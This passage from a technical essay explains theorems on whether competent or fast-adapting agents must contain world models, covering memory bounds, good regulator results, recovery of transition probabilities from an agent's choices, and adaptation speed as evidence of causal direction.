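| Red | 0.6 | −1 | A | A |
| Blue | 0.7 | +1 | A | B |
| Green | 0.7 | +1 | A | B |

The agent now needs two memory states. Blue and green still share one because they give the same posterior, so distinguishing them could not improve any bet on the target's wing. If the three colours are equally common, recording the exact colour takes 1.58 bits, while the two-state memory takes 0.92.

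The bet requires the agent to distinguish two beliefs only if they fall on opposite sides of its threshold. If a yellow wall made the east wing 80% likely, the agent would accept the bet just as it does after a blue wall, so the smallest memory would not distinguish the two walls. Adding a second bet that wins 1 and loses 3 would make the distinction necessary, because that bet is worth taking only above 75%, so the agent should take it after a yellow wall but not a blue one. The memory would have to distinguish every possible probability only if the later problems included bets with thresholds everywhere between 0% and 100%.

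When predictions are scored by log-loss, the ideal output is the posterior, so a network needs different memory states for posteriors of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. A single prediction therefore requires much finer distinctions than a single choice by an agent.

### Early experience and later problems

In meta-learning, the hidden state $S$ is the unknown task, the first round of data is the agent's early experience of it, and $h$ is the recurrent network's activity. The second round is what the agent encounters later in the same task. Training for fast adaptation resembles Wentworth's setup because the agent must extract useful information from a few early steps before it is clear exactly what it will need.

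How much an agent must remember about its environment depends on what it may have to do later. In Duan's mazes, the target stayed in place between the two episodes, so an agent that had found it needed to remember only a route back. If the trainer instead moved the target before the second episode and told the agent its new location, any corridor seen in the first episode might lie on the best route, so the agent would need to remember much more of the map.

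The same scheme fits the slow learning in the outer loop, where the training tasks are the first round of data, the weights are the memory, and a new task is the second round. A wide range of new tasks would favour weights that capture what the environments have in common. Here $S$ stands for the general rules of the environments, so a model of $S$ would be general knowledge rather than a map of one maze.

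*Convergence Towards World-Models* makes a similar argument informally. A system under selection starts without information about which features of the world affect its score, so it benefits from learning as many regularities as it can and searching them for the ones that matter. The argument does not account for the memory needed to store all these regularities. It also needs a reason why selection would keep knowledge that has not yet improved the score. Varied later problems provide one, since knowledge that is useless in one task can earn reward in another.

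### Whether real training meets the conditions

Trained networks rarely play optimally, and they can lose a distinction with little effect on their score. A network that ignores the wall's colour and always predicts the east wing with probability 0.667, the average over the three equally common colours, loses only about 0.007 bits per prediction compared with the ideal. Ignoring the colour matters more in the bet. An agent without memory does best by accepting every time, which gains 0.33 points on average, while an agent that refuses after red walls averages 0.67. Training is more likely to produce the distinctions that affect the score most. Wentworth's proof doesn't cover nearly optimal agents, but theorems based on regret, which a later section covers, allow for imperfect agents.

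A theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2004 also covers imperfect performance, though it promises less. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains it as a limit on how far a policy can reduce the entropy of its environment:

$$\Delta H \leq \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(S; A)$$

Here $\Delta H$ is the drop in entropy from the environment's initial state $S$ to its final state. $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is the largest drop that any policy could achieve, from any starting distribution, without information about $S$. The mutual information $I(S;A)$ is the number of bits that the action $A$ reveals about $S$. To beat every blind policy by $n$ bits, a policy must use at least $n$ bits of information about $S$.

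The post illustrates this with a game. A computer picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits at random, and the player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs its own string. The player tries to minimise the entropy of the output, which starts at 5 bits. A player who sees none of the computer's digits can reduce it to 4.94 bits at best. A player who sees the first digit can reach 4.85 bits, and one who sees all five can reach zero. In this game no blind policy, meaning one that uses no information about the string, can remove more than 1 bit, even from a more favourable starting distribution. A player who removes all 5 bits must therefore have at least 4 bits of information about the string.

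Information doesn't guarantee success. A player who sees the whole string and always enters its exact opposite has 5 bits of information but removes no entropy. The post therefore treats mutual information as probably necessary for a world model but not sufficient. If an agent acts from memory alone, its memory must hold at least as much information about the state as its actions do. The theorem sets a minimum for how much information is stored, but doesn't determine what that information is about or how it changes.

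Memory-based meta-learning with a recurrent network clearly satisfies the condition that information arrives in rounds, since whatever the network will need later has to pass through $h$. A transformer, by contrast, can look back at its whole input while it forms each prediction, so it can wait until a question comes to work out what the early examples imply.

The most doubtful point is whether training penalizes networks for using memory. The usual training objective measures prediction errors or lost reward and does not penalize information stored in the hidden state. A recurrent network's fixed number of units limits how much it can store, but a network that needs one bit and has room for a thousand can fill the rest with useless information without doing worse on the objective. Noise, penalties on large weights and the difficulty of holding a signal over many steps may all make useless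 information harder to keep, though none of them guarantees the smallest memory. Designers can also shrink the memory or add an explicit penalty on the information it holds. Later experiments show that without such measures, trained networks do store more than they need.

Part of the theorem still holds when memory is unlimited. Steps 2 and 3 don't depend on a memory limit, so an optimal player's memory must still differ whenever the posterior differs, and someone who could read the memory could in principle work out the posterior. But a raw log of observations also meets this condition. If the maze agent simply stored the colour of the wall, it would have all the information it needed for the bet, but would have to do the inference afterwards. Limiting memory rules out the log and forces the agent to merge blue with green.

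Whoever designs the training decides how varied the later problems are. If the tasks are narrow, the network needs to remember only what they require, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to prepare for problems that never occur in training. Wentworth's regulator also acts only once, after all the data have arrived, whereas a meta-learner acts throughout, and its early actions determine which evidence it gets. An agent that will only have to make the guess therefore has no reason even to look at the wall.

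### The triviality objection

Imran Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that theorems of this family define "model" so permissively that even systems with no model in any useful sense count as having one. He illustrates this for the good regulator theorem with a golf putt on ground that slopes towards the hole from every side. The ball goes in whatever the angle of the putter, so the simplest regulator keeps the putter at a fixed angle, say 63 degrees. A constant angle is still a function of the hole's location, so the fixed putter counts as a model of that location under the theorem's definition.

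His main target is the internal model principle, a more rigorous result from control theory. A controller that has to cancel a regular vibration can use its errors to adjust. Once the cancellation is perfect, the error signal is zero, yet the controller must keep producing the right counter-movement. The pattern for that movement must therefore come from inside the controller.

Thobani examines the general version of the theorem, by the control theorist W. M. Wonham, in which the environment produces disturbances. The theorem assumes that the states of the controller and of the thing it controls are functions of the environment's state, and that the sequence of controller states reveals the environment's initial state. It also assumes that regulation eventually becomes perfect, and that the controller's next state then depends only on its present one. Under these assumptions, every state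 of the environment corresponds to a different state of the controller, so the controller's changes mirror those of the environment.

Thobani's first counterexample is a bicycle's suspension spring. Each ground height compresses the spring to a different length, and he shows that the spring meets all the theorem's conditions on terrain that gradually levels out. Yet the spring only reacts to the ground under the wheel and can't be used to predict the ground ahead. One could reply that a genuine model must keep running when the environment no longer acts on it.

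Thobani answers with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock far up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. The rock stays there, and radioactive decay inside it acts as a clock. The height of every later wave can be worked out from the rock's position and clock, so under a suitable grouping of its states the rock mirrors the waves without further contact with them. But the rock does not use this information. He concludes that a model must make predictions about its target that an agent can use to guide behaviour.

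Harwood, in *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle* (2025), accepts the proof but shares much of the criticism. He argues that a world model ought to respond to changes in the world, whereas two accurate clocks in different towns mirror each other even though moving the hands of one doesn't change the other. He also notes that the principle covers only states in which regulation is perfect, whereas an agent needs a model of bad situations to get out of them. In a discussion of his explainer, *The Internal Model Principle*, a reader suggested that the theorem merely assumes its conclusion. Harwood largely agreed, and replied that the substantial claim is that real controllers satisfy the assumptions.

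These examples are weaker objections to Wentworth's two-round theorem. On the sloping ground, every angle is equally good in every case, so the set of problems isn't rich and the smallest memory stores nothing about the hole. The rock chooses no actions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Where the theorem does apply, every distinction in the memory changes some later choice, which mostly satisfies Thobani's requirement that the agent use its model. The requirement for predictions is harder to meet because the agent need not forecast anything. Readers who reserve "model" for something that can simulate the future will therefore find the theorem's conclusion too weak.

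### Agents with no evident model

Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike behaviour in simulations and robots, have built many agents that succeed with no apparent model. Some follow the design of Valentino Braitenberg's imagined vehicles, whose sensors connect almost directly to their motors. These agents look like counterexamples to the claim that good regulators need models. A commenter on Harwood's generalisation raised the same difficulty using an ordinary thermostat, and asked for a practical case that the theorem does cover. Harwood replied that his generalisation was a toy model and that he could not think of a case that would meet all of the commenter's objections.

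Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, respond by changing what it means to have a model. An observer chooses which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if, within these, there is a set $R$ of combinations that the pair never leaves once it is inside. The observer can then interpret each agent state $x$ as a belief:

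$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in R \,\}$$

Here $y$ is a state of the environment. The belief is the set of environment states that can occur with $x$, with no probabilities attached.

For example, suppose a heater has two states, on and off. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The heater switches off when the room reaches 22 degrees, switches on when it reaches 20, and otherwise stays as it is. After the first switch, the room is always at 20 or 21 degrees at the start of a step if the heater is on, and at 21 or 22 if it is off. The observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 20 or 21 degrees.

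These beliefs change consistently. If the room is at 20 or 21 and the heater runs for one step, the room must then be at 21 or 22. If the sensor shows that the room is below 22, it must be at 21. The heater stays on, and the belief that goes with "on" is again that the room is at 20 or 21. This belief is less precise than the evidence allows but doesn't contradict it. Virgo and colleagues permit such forgetting and require only that the new belief include every possibility the evidence leaves open.

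They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can ascribe to it beliefs of this kind and goals that the beliefs always satisfy. The proof is short because the beliefs are another description of $R$. If the agent and environment together never leave $R$, the environment's next state is always among those that $R$ pairs with the agent's next state. The theorem therefore covers the artificial-life agents and the thermostat, without Conant and Ashby's simplicity requirement.

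Because the theorem is so general, the model it ascribes to a system may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief ascribed to it never changes, however complicated the events around the door. The theorem also ascribes a model to a detective who eliminates suspects one by one, and that model changes with every clue. Virgo and colleagues place many artificial-life agents between these extremes and leave open how to separate the trivial parts of an interpretation from the rest.

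The beliefs that Virgo and colleagues attribute to an agent depend on the observer as well as the agent, since a different choice of goal or of $R$ can give the same agent different beliefs. The observer must already know the environment to write $R$ down, so the method doesn't recover an unknown world model from an agent's behaviour. It gives an as-if model whose updates are consistent but may lose information, whereas under Wentworth's conditions the memory must keep every distinction that matters later. The proof covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and Virgo and colleagues say that how to extend it to systems that involve chance is not obvious.

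## Recovering a world model from a competent agent's choices

In the theorem of Virgo and colleagues, the observer has to know the environment before attributing beliefs to an agent. An observer who doesn't know the environment can also learn about it from the agent. If an agent reliably picks the likelier of two outcomes, each choice gives a little information about the odds, and enough choices let the observer estimate them closely. Several recent selection theorems rest on this idea. A selection theorem proves that any system performing well enough on a given range of tasks must have a certain internal structure.

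### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose a maze contains a door that opens with probability 0.3 when pushed and then swings shut. An observer who doesn't know this probability asks the agent to press one of two buttons and then push the door ten times. The agent succeeds if it pressed the left button and the door opens at most $k$ times, or if it pressed the right button and the door opens more than $k$ times. Because it has to choose before its first push, a competent agent presses the button whose condition is more likely to be met.

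| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

The observer raises $k$ one step at a time and notes where the agent switches from right to left. Here it switches at 3, and dividing by the ten pushes gives the correct probability of 0.3. A perfect agent always switches at the median number of openings, which is within one of the average, so the estimate can be wrong by up to 0.1 with ten pushes and up to 0.01 with a hundred. The observer recovers the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

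This procedure comes from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). It also works with agents that make mistakes. An agent with failure rate $\delta$ achieves every goal with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent can press the worse button only when the two chances are nearly equal, which never happens in the table. If $\delta$ is 0.4, it might already press left at $k=2$, because 0.38 is more than 60% of 0.62. The observer would then estimate the probability as 0.2.

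### Competence under announced changes

An earlier theorem uses changes to the environment in place of repeated attempts. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that still decides well after its environment changes must have learned a causal model. This model is a graph of which variables influence which, together with the probabilities of the effects.

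Suppose an agent has to bet on whether a lamp is lit, without seeing the lamp or its switch, and earns 1 point if it is right. When the switch is on, the lamp lights with probability 0.8. An observer who wants to find this probability tells the agent that someone will force the lamp off with probability $q$, and will otherwise turn the switch on. The chance that the lamp is lit is then $0.8(1-q)$, so the agent should bet on "lit" until $q$ reaches 0.375. The observer can find that value by varying $q$ until the bet changes, and then calculate $0.5/(1-0.375) = 0.8$. The observer then repeats the procedure with the switch turned off, forcing the lamp on instead of off if it would otherwise be lit less than half the time. If the two probabilities differ, the switch affects the lamp.

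The agent is told exactly which variable changes, by what rule, and, if the change is random, with what probability. It isn't told how the change affects the other variables, and it gets no practice in the altered environment. In the example, it is told that someone will turn the switch on, but not how often this lights the lamp. The changes in the theorem are local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone. Fixing a variable, reversing it and adding a constant to it are examples.

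The theorem assumes that the agent decides optimally under every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables. For almost all environments, its decisions then determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the agent's payoff, including variables it never observes. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that alters only the spread of another and leaves the average payoff unchanged. If the agent has some regret, the recovered probabilities are approximate and weak causal links may be lost. When the regret is small, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also ran the recovery on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables, and measured how its accuracy depended on regret.

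The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a doctor's classification of patients by risk. It doesn't cover an agent moving through a maze, because the agent's moves change its location. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to decisions that do affect the environment, since the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs.

The theorem doesn't imply that training will produce such an agent. For example, records of diseases and symptoms from one unchanging population are generally as consistent with symptoms causing diseases as with diseases causing symptoms. If the training data don't determine the causal direction, no training method can guarantee low regret under all the changes. Data from altered environments can reveal the direction, and so can the speed at which a learner adapts to an alteration.

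A meta-learner usually has to discover what is different about a new task. Richens and Everitt point out that this is harder than adapting to a change the agent is told about, so it requires all the same knowledge. The theorem therefore also applies to an agent that infers the change from its observations, provided its regret is still low. A meta-learner that needs many steps to notice the change doesn't meet this condition until it has noticed.

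### One environment and many goals

In the 2025 theorem, the environment is fixed and the goals vary. The agent sees the full state, every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent acts without randomness, so it always presses the same button in the same situation. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the length of the longest sequence. Each push of the door adds two sub-goals, one for reaching and pushing the door and one for the required result. The initial button press adds one more, so a goal with ten pushes has depth 21.

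If an agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ on all goals up to depth $n$, the observer can estimate every transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose a door opens half the time and an agent can handle goals of depth 201, which corresponds to 100 pushes, with a failure rate of 0.1. The error is then at most $\sqrt{0.5/180}$, or about 0.053.

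Even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. With a failure rate of 0.9, the error bound is 0.16 at depth 201 but returns to 0.053 at depth 1,801. The guarantee is much weaker relative to the probability of rare events. If the door opens only once in a hundred pushes, the error at depth 201 and a failure rate of 0.1 can be slightly larger than the probability of it opening, so the agent could treat the door as permanently locked. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited horizons or limited competence need only a sparse model that covers the common transitions.

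The experimenters tested the recovery in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using a simpler version of the method that offers the agent a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. The agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the condition of the theorem, but the method still worked on average. With goals of depth up to 50, the mean error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Extending the depth to 600 reduced these figures only to 0.155 and 0.031, presumably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned.

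All these agents were model-based. They estimated the transition probabilities from experience and planned with the estimates. The recovery method used only their choices, so the experiment shows that the method can extract a model from an imperfect agent that has one. The experiment provides no evidence about whether an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one.

### Agents with only immediate goals

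The bound is uninformative at depth 1. Richens and colleagues prove that this limit doesn't come from their method, because an agent can be optimal for immediate goals without knowing anything about the transition probabilities. An immediate goal specifies which states are acceptable after the next action. To achieve it as often as possible, the agent needs to know only which action is best for each set of acceptable states. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is equally good whatever the probabilities are, so the observer can't use the agent's choices to rule out any value of any probability.

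An immediate goal makes the agent compare one action with another, while a goal about ten pushes of the same door makes it compare a probability with a number, such as 3 out of 10. An observer could also make a one-step agent compare probabilities with numbers by offering it lotteries with known odds. The agent would then have to know the probabilities, so the need for long goals depends partly on which kinds of goal the theorem allows.

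Pursuing many goals in one environment also requires less causal knowledge than coping with changes to it. Suppose each state consists of two variables, $X$ and $Y$, and $X$ influences $Y$ at every moment. An agent can plan perfectly with the transition function for the pair, but that function is almost always also consistent with $Y$ influencing $X$. The agent needs to know which variable influences the other to predict what happens when someone interferes with $Y$ directly.

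### Random choices and partial models

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that the argument also applies to an agent that chooses at random, as long as its failure rate is below one half. The limit is natural because an agent that tosses a coin to choose its button, and carries out the rest of the goal properly, succeeds half the time. Its failure rate is therefore never above one half, yet its choice of button reveals nothing. Below that limit, the agent has to favour the better button whenever the two chances differ enough, so an observer who can see its choice probabilities can locate the point where its preference switches. The guarantee is a little weaker than for an agent without randomness. In the example with 100 pushes, the largest possible error rises from 0.053 to about 0.08.

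Cifuentes also extends the theorem to partially observed environments and to agents that can handle far fewer goals. The number of goals of depth $n$ grows doubly exponentially with $n$, but the extension needs only goals that combine two sequences, whose number grows singly exponentially. Its error shrinks as $1/n$, apart from a logarithmic factor.

A competent agent may also have good reason to ignore much of its environment. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove that if an agent is competent only at a particular set of intended outcomes, its policy encodes a partial model covering the actions that serve those outcomes. The model's error shrinks as the agent's planning depth grows, and increases rapidly if the description of the agent's intentions is wrong. In the maze, an agent that never needs the upper floor might have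 an accurate model of only the ground floor.

### Hidden facts and what memory must keep apart

A theorem about meta-learning has to allow for facts the agent can't see. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves results for such settings, and these also cover agents that make random choices. They assume a limit only on the agent's average regret, whereas the 2025 theorem assumes a limit on the failure rate for every goal. Nayebi describes the work of Khetarpal's group, and a 2026 paper on optimal reward maximisers by Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and Alex Altair, as recovery results for fully observed settings. He describes Cifuentes's extension as limited to goals the agent can fully observe.

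The proofs treat each either-or goal as a bet. If one side wins with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}+m$ and the other with $\tfrac{1}{2}-m$, an agent that picks the worse side with probability $w$ has a regret of

$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

Regret here is the shortfall in the agent's chance of winning, as a fraction of the best possible chance. An agent that bets at random loses 37.5% of the achievable success rate when the odds are 80 to 20, but only 2% when they are 51 to 49. An agent with low average regret must therefore be right about lopsided bets but can often be wrong about close ones.

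In a fully observed environment, this is enough to recover an approximate transition function, but the guarantee is much weaker than the one from 2025. With 100 attempts, an average regret of 0.1 and transitions that succeed half the time, the main terms of the bound allow a mean error of about 0.32. More attempts can't lower the bound below 0.1, because an agent with that average regret might be badly wrong about some transitions and perfect on the rest.

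Nayebi also shows that even an exact transition function is not enough to answer some causal questions. In one environment, a hidden coin toss alone determines the next state. In another, the coin and the action determine it together, so that switching the action reverses the result. Both environments have the same transition function, because each result occurs half the time after either action. But if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion, the result would have been the same in the first environment and reversed in the second.

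Hidden facts make recovery harder because different hidden processes can produce the same observations. Nayebi therefore asks only what the agent must be able to predict. A test is a series of actions and a set of results, such as "walk east for ten steps and find the target". The agent bets on whether the result will occur, and the environment then carries out the actions. Each test has some probability of success given the agent's history, meaning everything it has seen and done so far. The predictive state is the list of these probabilities for a given history, and an agent with the correct belief state could compute it.

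Even perfect bets at even odds don't reveal these probabilities. If the target is in the east wing with probability 0.6 or 0.9, the agent bets on the east wing either way, like the agent in the previous section that only had to guess. The observer needs a range of odds. Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeats this for $K$ evenly spaced chances. The share of cases in which the agent prefers the test is the observer's estimate. With average regret $\bar{\delta}$, the mean squared error of these estimates is at most

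$$2\bar{\delta} + \frac{1}{4K^2}$$

With ten lotteries and perfect play, the typical error is at most 0.05. With an average regret of 0.01, this limit rises to 0.15. Under further assumptions, including that the predictive state changes linearly with each new observation, the observer can also recover the rules that govern those changes.

These results describe what an observer can compute, but another of Nayebi's theorems constrains the agent's memory. Suppose an agent is about to start its second episode in a maze. In one history it found the target in the east wing, and in another it found the target in the west wing, but the view from the entrance is the same. Walking east would reach the target with probability 0.9 after the first history and 0.1 after the second. If the agent's memory is in the same state after both histories, it has to bet the same way in both cases, and its average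 regret over the two is at least 0.44.

The general result concerns randomly drawn pairs of histories with the same last observation. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent's memory merges the pair and that a randomly drawn test calls for opposite bets, with both probabilities at least $\gamma$ away from one half. The average regret is then at least

$$\bar{\delta} \geq \frac{q}{2} \cdot \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}$$

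In the maze example, $\gamma$ is 0.4, so an agent with an average regret of 0.02 could merge histories in this harmful way in at most 4.5% of draws. This bound shows that the agent stores information about the distinctions that the tests cover, which is the third of the five senses of having a model. The bound is a counterpart to Wentworth's result about limited memory. It also allows for imperfect agents, but it applies only to confident bets at even odds.

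A complete log of observations would satisfy this theorem, as it would Wentworth's. To rule this out, Nayebi also assumes that memory makes only the distinctions the confident bets require. Under this assumption, any two successful agents have equivalent memories on the histories in question, meaning an observer could translate one agent's memory states into the other's.

### Knowing an environment and learning a new one

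The 2025 theorem does not model learning. It considers an agent with whatever knowledge it already has of a single environment, and the failure rate measures only how often the agent fails to achieve its goals. If one agent needed a thousand training steps and another needed a billion to become equally competent, the theorem would apply equally to both. The goals also have no deadlines, so the agent may take any number of steps to return to the door.

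The theorem therefore can't show that selection for learning efficiency produces a world model, although it would apply to a fast learner that eventually becomes competent at many goals. Suppose an observer asks a meta-trained agent about a sticking door before the agent has taken a step in a new maze. The agent can answer only from what its training mazes had in common, so its answer could reveal general knowledge of doors but no knowledge of this one. The observer has to let the agent explore the maze before testing whether it has formed a model of it.

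The results for hidden facts are closer to the meta-learning case. The first section treated the unknown task $M$ as a hidden part of the state, and Nayebi's framework can accommodate this when the number of possible tasks is finite. The history is then the agent's experience of the task so far, and the probability of each test is an average over tasks, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Nayebi defines regret by comparing the agent's bet with the best bet anyone could make from the same history. Unavoidable ignorance of the task therefore doesn't add to the agent's regret, but failing to use the evidence it has does.

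The two-coin game from the second section shows how this connects to learning speed. One coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. After three heads and then a tail, the next toss is heads with probability 0.76. After four tails in a row, the probability is 0.20. Both histories end in a tail, and an agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them has an average regret of at least 0.34 on bets about the next toss. If many of the bets come this early, an agent can keep its regret low only by learning quickly, which requires storing the evidence about which coin it is betting on. Nayebi draws a similar conclusion for environments that switch between regimes, where an agent's memory must preserve any difference between regimes that reverses a confident bet.

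Applied to meta-learning, the theorem doesn't explain how an agent should explore, because the tests prescribe the agent's actions and the histories come from a fixed distribution. Ordinary meta-training also doesn't include explicit bets. An agent trained for reward faces the equivalent of a bet only where its choice of the more rewarding action depends on a prediction. A network trained to predict under log-loss faces a far wider range of tests.

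### Whether a recoverable model is a model

An observer can compute facts from an agent's choices that the agent itself never computes. Suppose a controller has a printed list that gives the correct button for every value of $k$ in the goal about the door. An observer could read the probability 0.3 from the point where the list switches from right to left. The controller only looks up one line at a time, and it couldn't use the list to simulate the maze or choose a route. On this objection, the theorems show that the choices contain the information but leave open whether the agent has a world model in any stronger sense.

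Richens and colleagues reply that an agent's policy is a function of its internal activations, so those activations must encode any information in the policy. They add that the recovered model is detailed enough to simulate the environment. This distinguishes their result from classical theorems that attribute beliefs to anyone with consistent preferences, since those beliefs can have nothing to do with the real environment. But they say they prove only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

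The reply does not show that the agent itself computes a probability. When the agent answers one question about the door, its activations need to contain only that answer. The rest of the information can stay in the weights, spread over thousands of separate responses. The observer collects the answers and uses the formula for the median to turn them into a probability.

The number of goals is a better reason to doubt that a real agent works like the printed list. A list covering every goal of even moderate depth would be impossibly long, whereas one compact table of transition probabilities serves for all of them. A network of limited size that handled all those goals would need a shorter way to produce its answers, and a model is an obvious candidate. This argument isn't part of the proof, though, which uses only about $n$ goals for each transition, few enough for a short list. The 2024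 and 2025 theorems therefore show only that the agent has a model in the second sense, a recoverable one.

The method can also miss a model that the agent has. An agent with an accurate model but poor planning might fail at so many goals that its choices reveal little about the model, though someone who examined its activations could still find it. If the agent has a mistaken model and acts consistently on it, a variant of the theorem recovers the mistaken model. That variant assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be evidence that one exists.

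None of these theorems shows that an agent represents anything its tasks never test. This is why Nayebi requires a good mix of bets. If "the door will stay shut" is almost always the right answer, an agent that always gives it will have low regret without distinguishing between doors. Similarly, Duan's mazes don't test whether an agent that has found a short route remembers the corridors off it.

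## Why fast adaptation can favour causal and modular structure

The recovery theorems apply however quickly an agent learned, but another argument depends on learning speed. If the world usually changes in one place at a time, a learner whose parts match the parts of the world can keep most of them and relearn only the rest. Training for fast adaptation should then favour such learners.

### Relearning one mechanism

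*A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (Bengio, Deleu and colleagues, 2019) explains its method with the example of rain, which causes people to open umbrellas but isn't caused by their doing so. A mechanism is the rule that determines the probability of each value of a variable, given its causes. A change in climate alters the chance of rain but not the mechanism that links rain to umbrellas.

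Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and a commuter opens an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. A causal model stores these three numbers. A reverse model of the same days stores how often the umbrella is open, and how likely rain is when it is open and when it is closed. If the climate shifts so that it rains on 60% of days, the stored numbers change as follows.

| Model | Stored probability | Before | After |
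|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Rain | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Causal | Open umbrella on a rainy day | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Causal | Open umbrella on a dry day | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reverse | Open umbrella | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Reverse | Rain when the umbrella is open | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Reverse | Rain when the umbrella is closed | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The causal model has one number to relearn and the reverse model has three.

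The gap widens when the variables have more values. Let a cause $A$ and an effect $B$ each have 10 possible values. The distribution $P(A)$ has 9 free numbers, because the ten probabilities add up to 1. The table for $P(B \mid A)$ has 9 free numbers for each value of $A$, or 90, so the causal model has 99 in total. The reverse model also has 99, with 9 for $P(B)$ and 90 for $P(A \mid B)$. If only $P(A)$ shifts, a learner using the causal model has to re-estimate 9 numbers, while a learner using the reverse model has to re-estimate all 99. With $N$ values per variable, the learners have to re-estimate $N-1$ and $N^2-1$ numbers respectively.

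Both models fit the data from before the shift equally well, as in the previous section's example of diseases and symptoms, and differ only during adaptation. Bengio and colleagues prove that the average gradient is zero for any part of a model that was already correct, has the right causes as its inputs, and describes a mechanism that didn't change. Gradient descent therefore changes that part only through random fluctuations. They add that the number of examples a model needs is roughly proportional to the number of parameters it has to fit, so the causal model should need about $N$ examples and the reverse model about $N^2$.

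### Using adaptation speed to find the cause

In simulations with 10 values per variable, Bengio and colleagues trained both models on one distribution, changed $P(A)$, and let the models adapt one example at a time. They repeated this for 100 starting distributions, with 100 changes to each. Both models ended up equally accurate, but the causal model reached that accuracy with fewer examples, and its lead was largest within the first 10 to 20.

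Their method uses this lead to infer the causal direction. A single number $\gamma$ represents the learner's belief that $A$ causes $B$, through the function $\sigma(\gamma) = 1/(1+e^{-\gamma})$, which always lies between 0 and 1. After each change in the world, both models predict every new example before learning from it. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the causal model gave to example $t$ just before seeing it. The model's likelihood over an episode of $T$ examples is

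$$\mathcal{L}_{A \to B} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

The model learns between one example and the next, so the product scores the whole course of learning and not only the final fit. Its negative logarithm is the total log-loss during adaptation, which makes this an explicit case of selection for learning efficiency. The outer loop adjusts $\gamma$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{R} = -\log\left[\sigma(\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{A \to B} + (1-\sigma(\gamma))\,\mathcal{L}_{B \to A}\right]$$

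and the gradient has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{R}}{\partial \gamma} = \sigma(\gamma) - \sigma(\gamma + \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log \mathcal{L}_{A \to B} - \log \mathcal{L}_{B \to A}$$

The second term is the posterior probability that $A$ causes $B$, given the episode. Suppose the learner starts with $\gamma = 0$, which gives both directions equal probability, and the causal model's log-likelihood over an episode is higher by $\Delta = 2$. The posterior is then 0.88 and the gradient is −0.38. A step of size 1 raises $\gamma$ to 0.38 and the belief from 0.5 to 0.59. Over many episodes, the belief converges on the direction with the smaller average loss during adaptation.

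The belief converged on the true direction within 500 episodes, both with 10 values per variable and with 100. In another test, small neural networks represented the conditional distributions, and the learner had a separate belief for each possible causal arrow. The learner recovered the correct graph in 50 to 100 episodes.

These experiments test the idea under favourable conditions. The experimenters built both candidate models, so the outer loop only had to choose between them. A network without these parts would have to form them first. They also changed only the distribution of the cause, $P(A)$. Bengio and colleagues expected a smaller advantage if $P(B \mid A)$ changed instead.

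### When the wrong direction adapts faster

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found cases in which the reverse model adapts faster. They begin with a gap in the counting argument. The standard guarantees for stochastic gradient descent typically don't depend on how many parameters have to change. They depend on how far the parameters have to move. After $T$ steps, the expected error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the new distribution $p^*$, is at most

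$$\frac{\delta / c + c B^2}{2\sqrt{T}}, \qquad \delta = \lVert \theta^{(0)} - \theta^* \rVert^2$$

Here $c$ sets the step size, $B$ limits the size of the gradients, and $\delta$ is the squared distance between the starting parameters and the best ones for the new distribution. Both models have the same $B$, so the one with the smaller $\delta$ should adapt faster. This is a worst-case bound, but in their simulations the distance correlated with adaptation speed.

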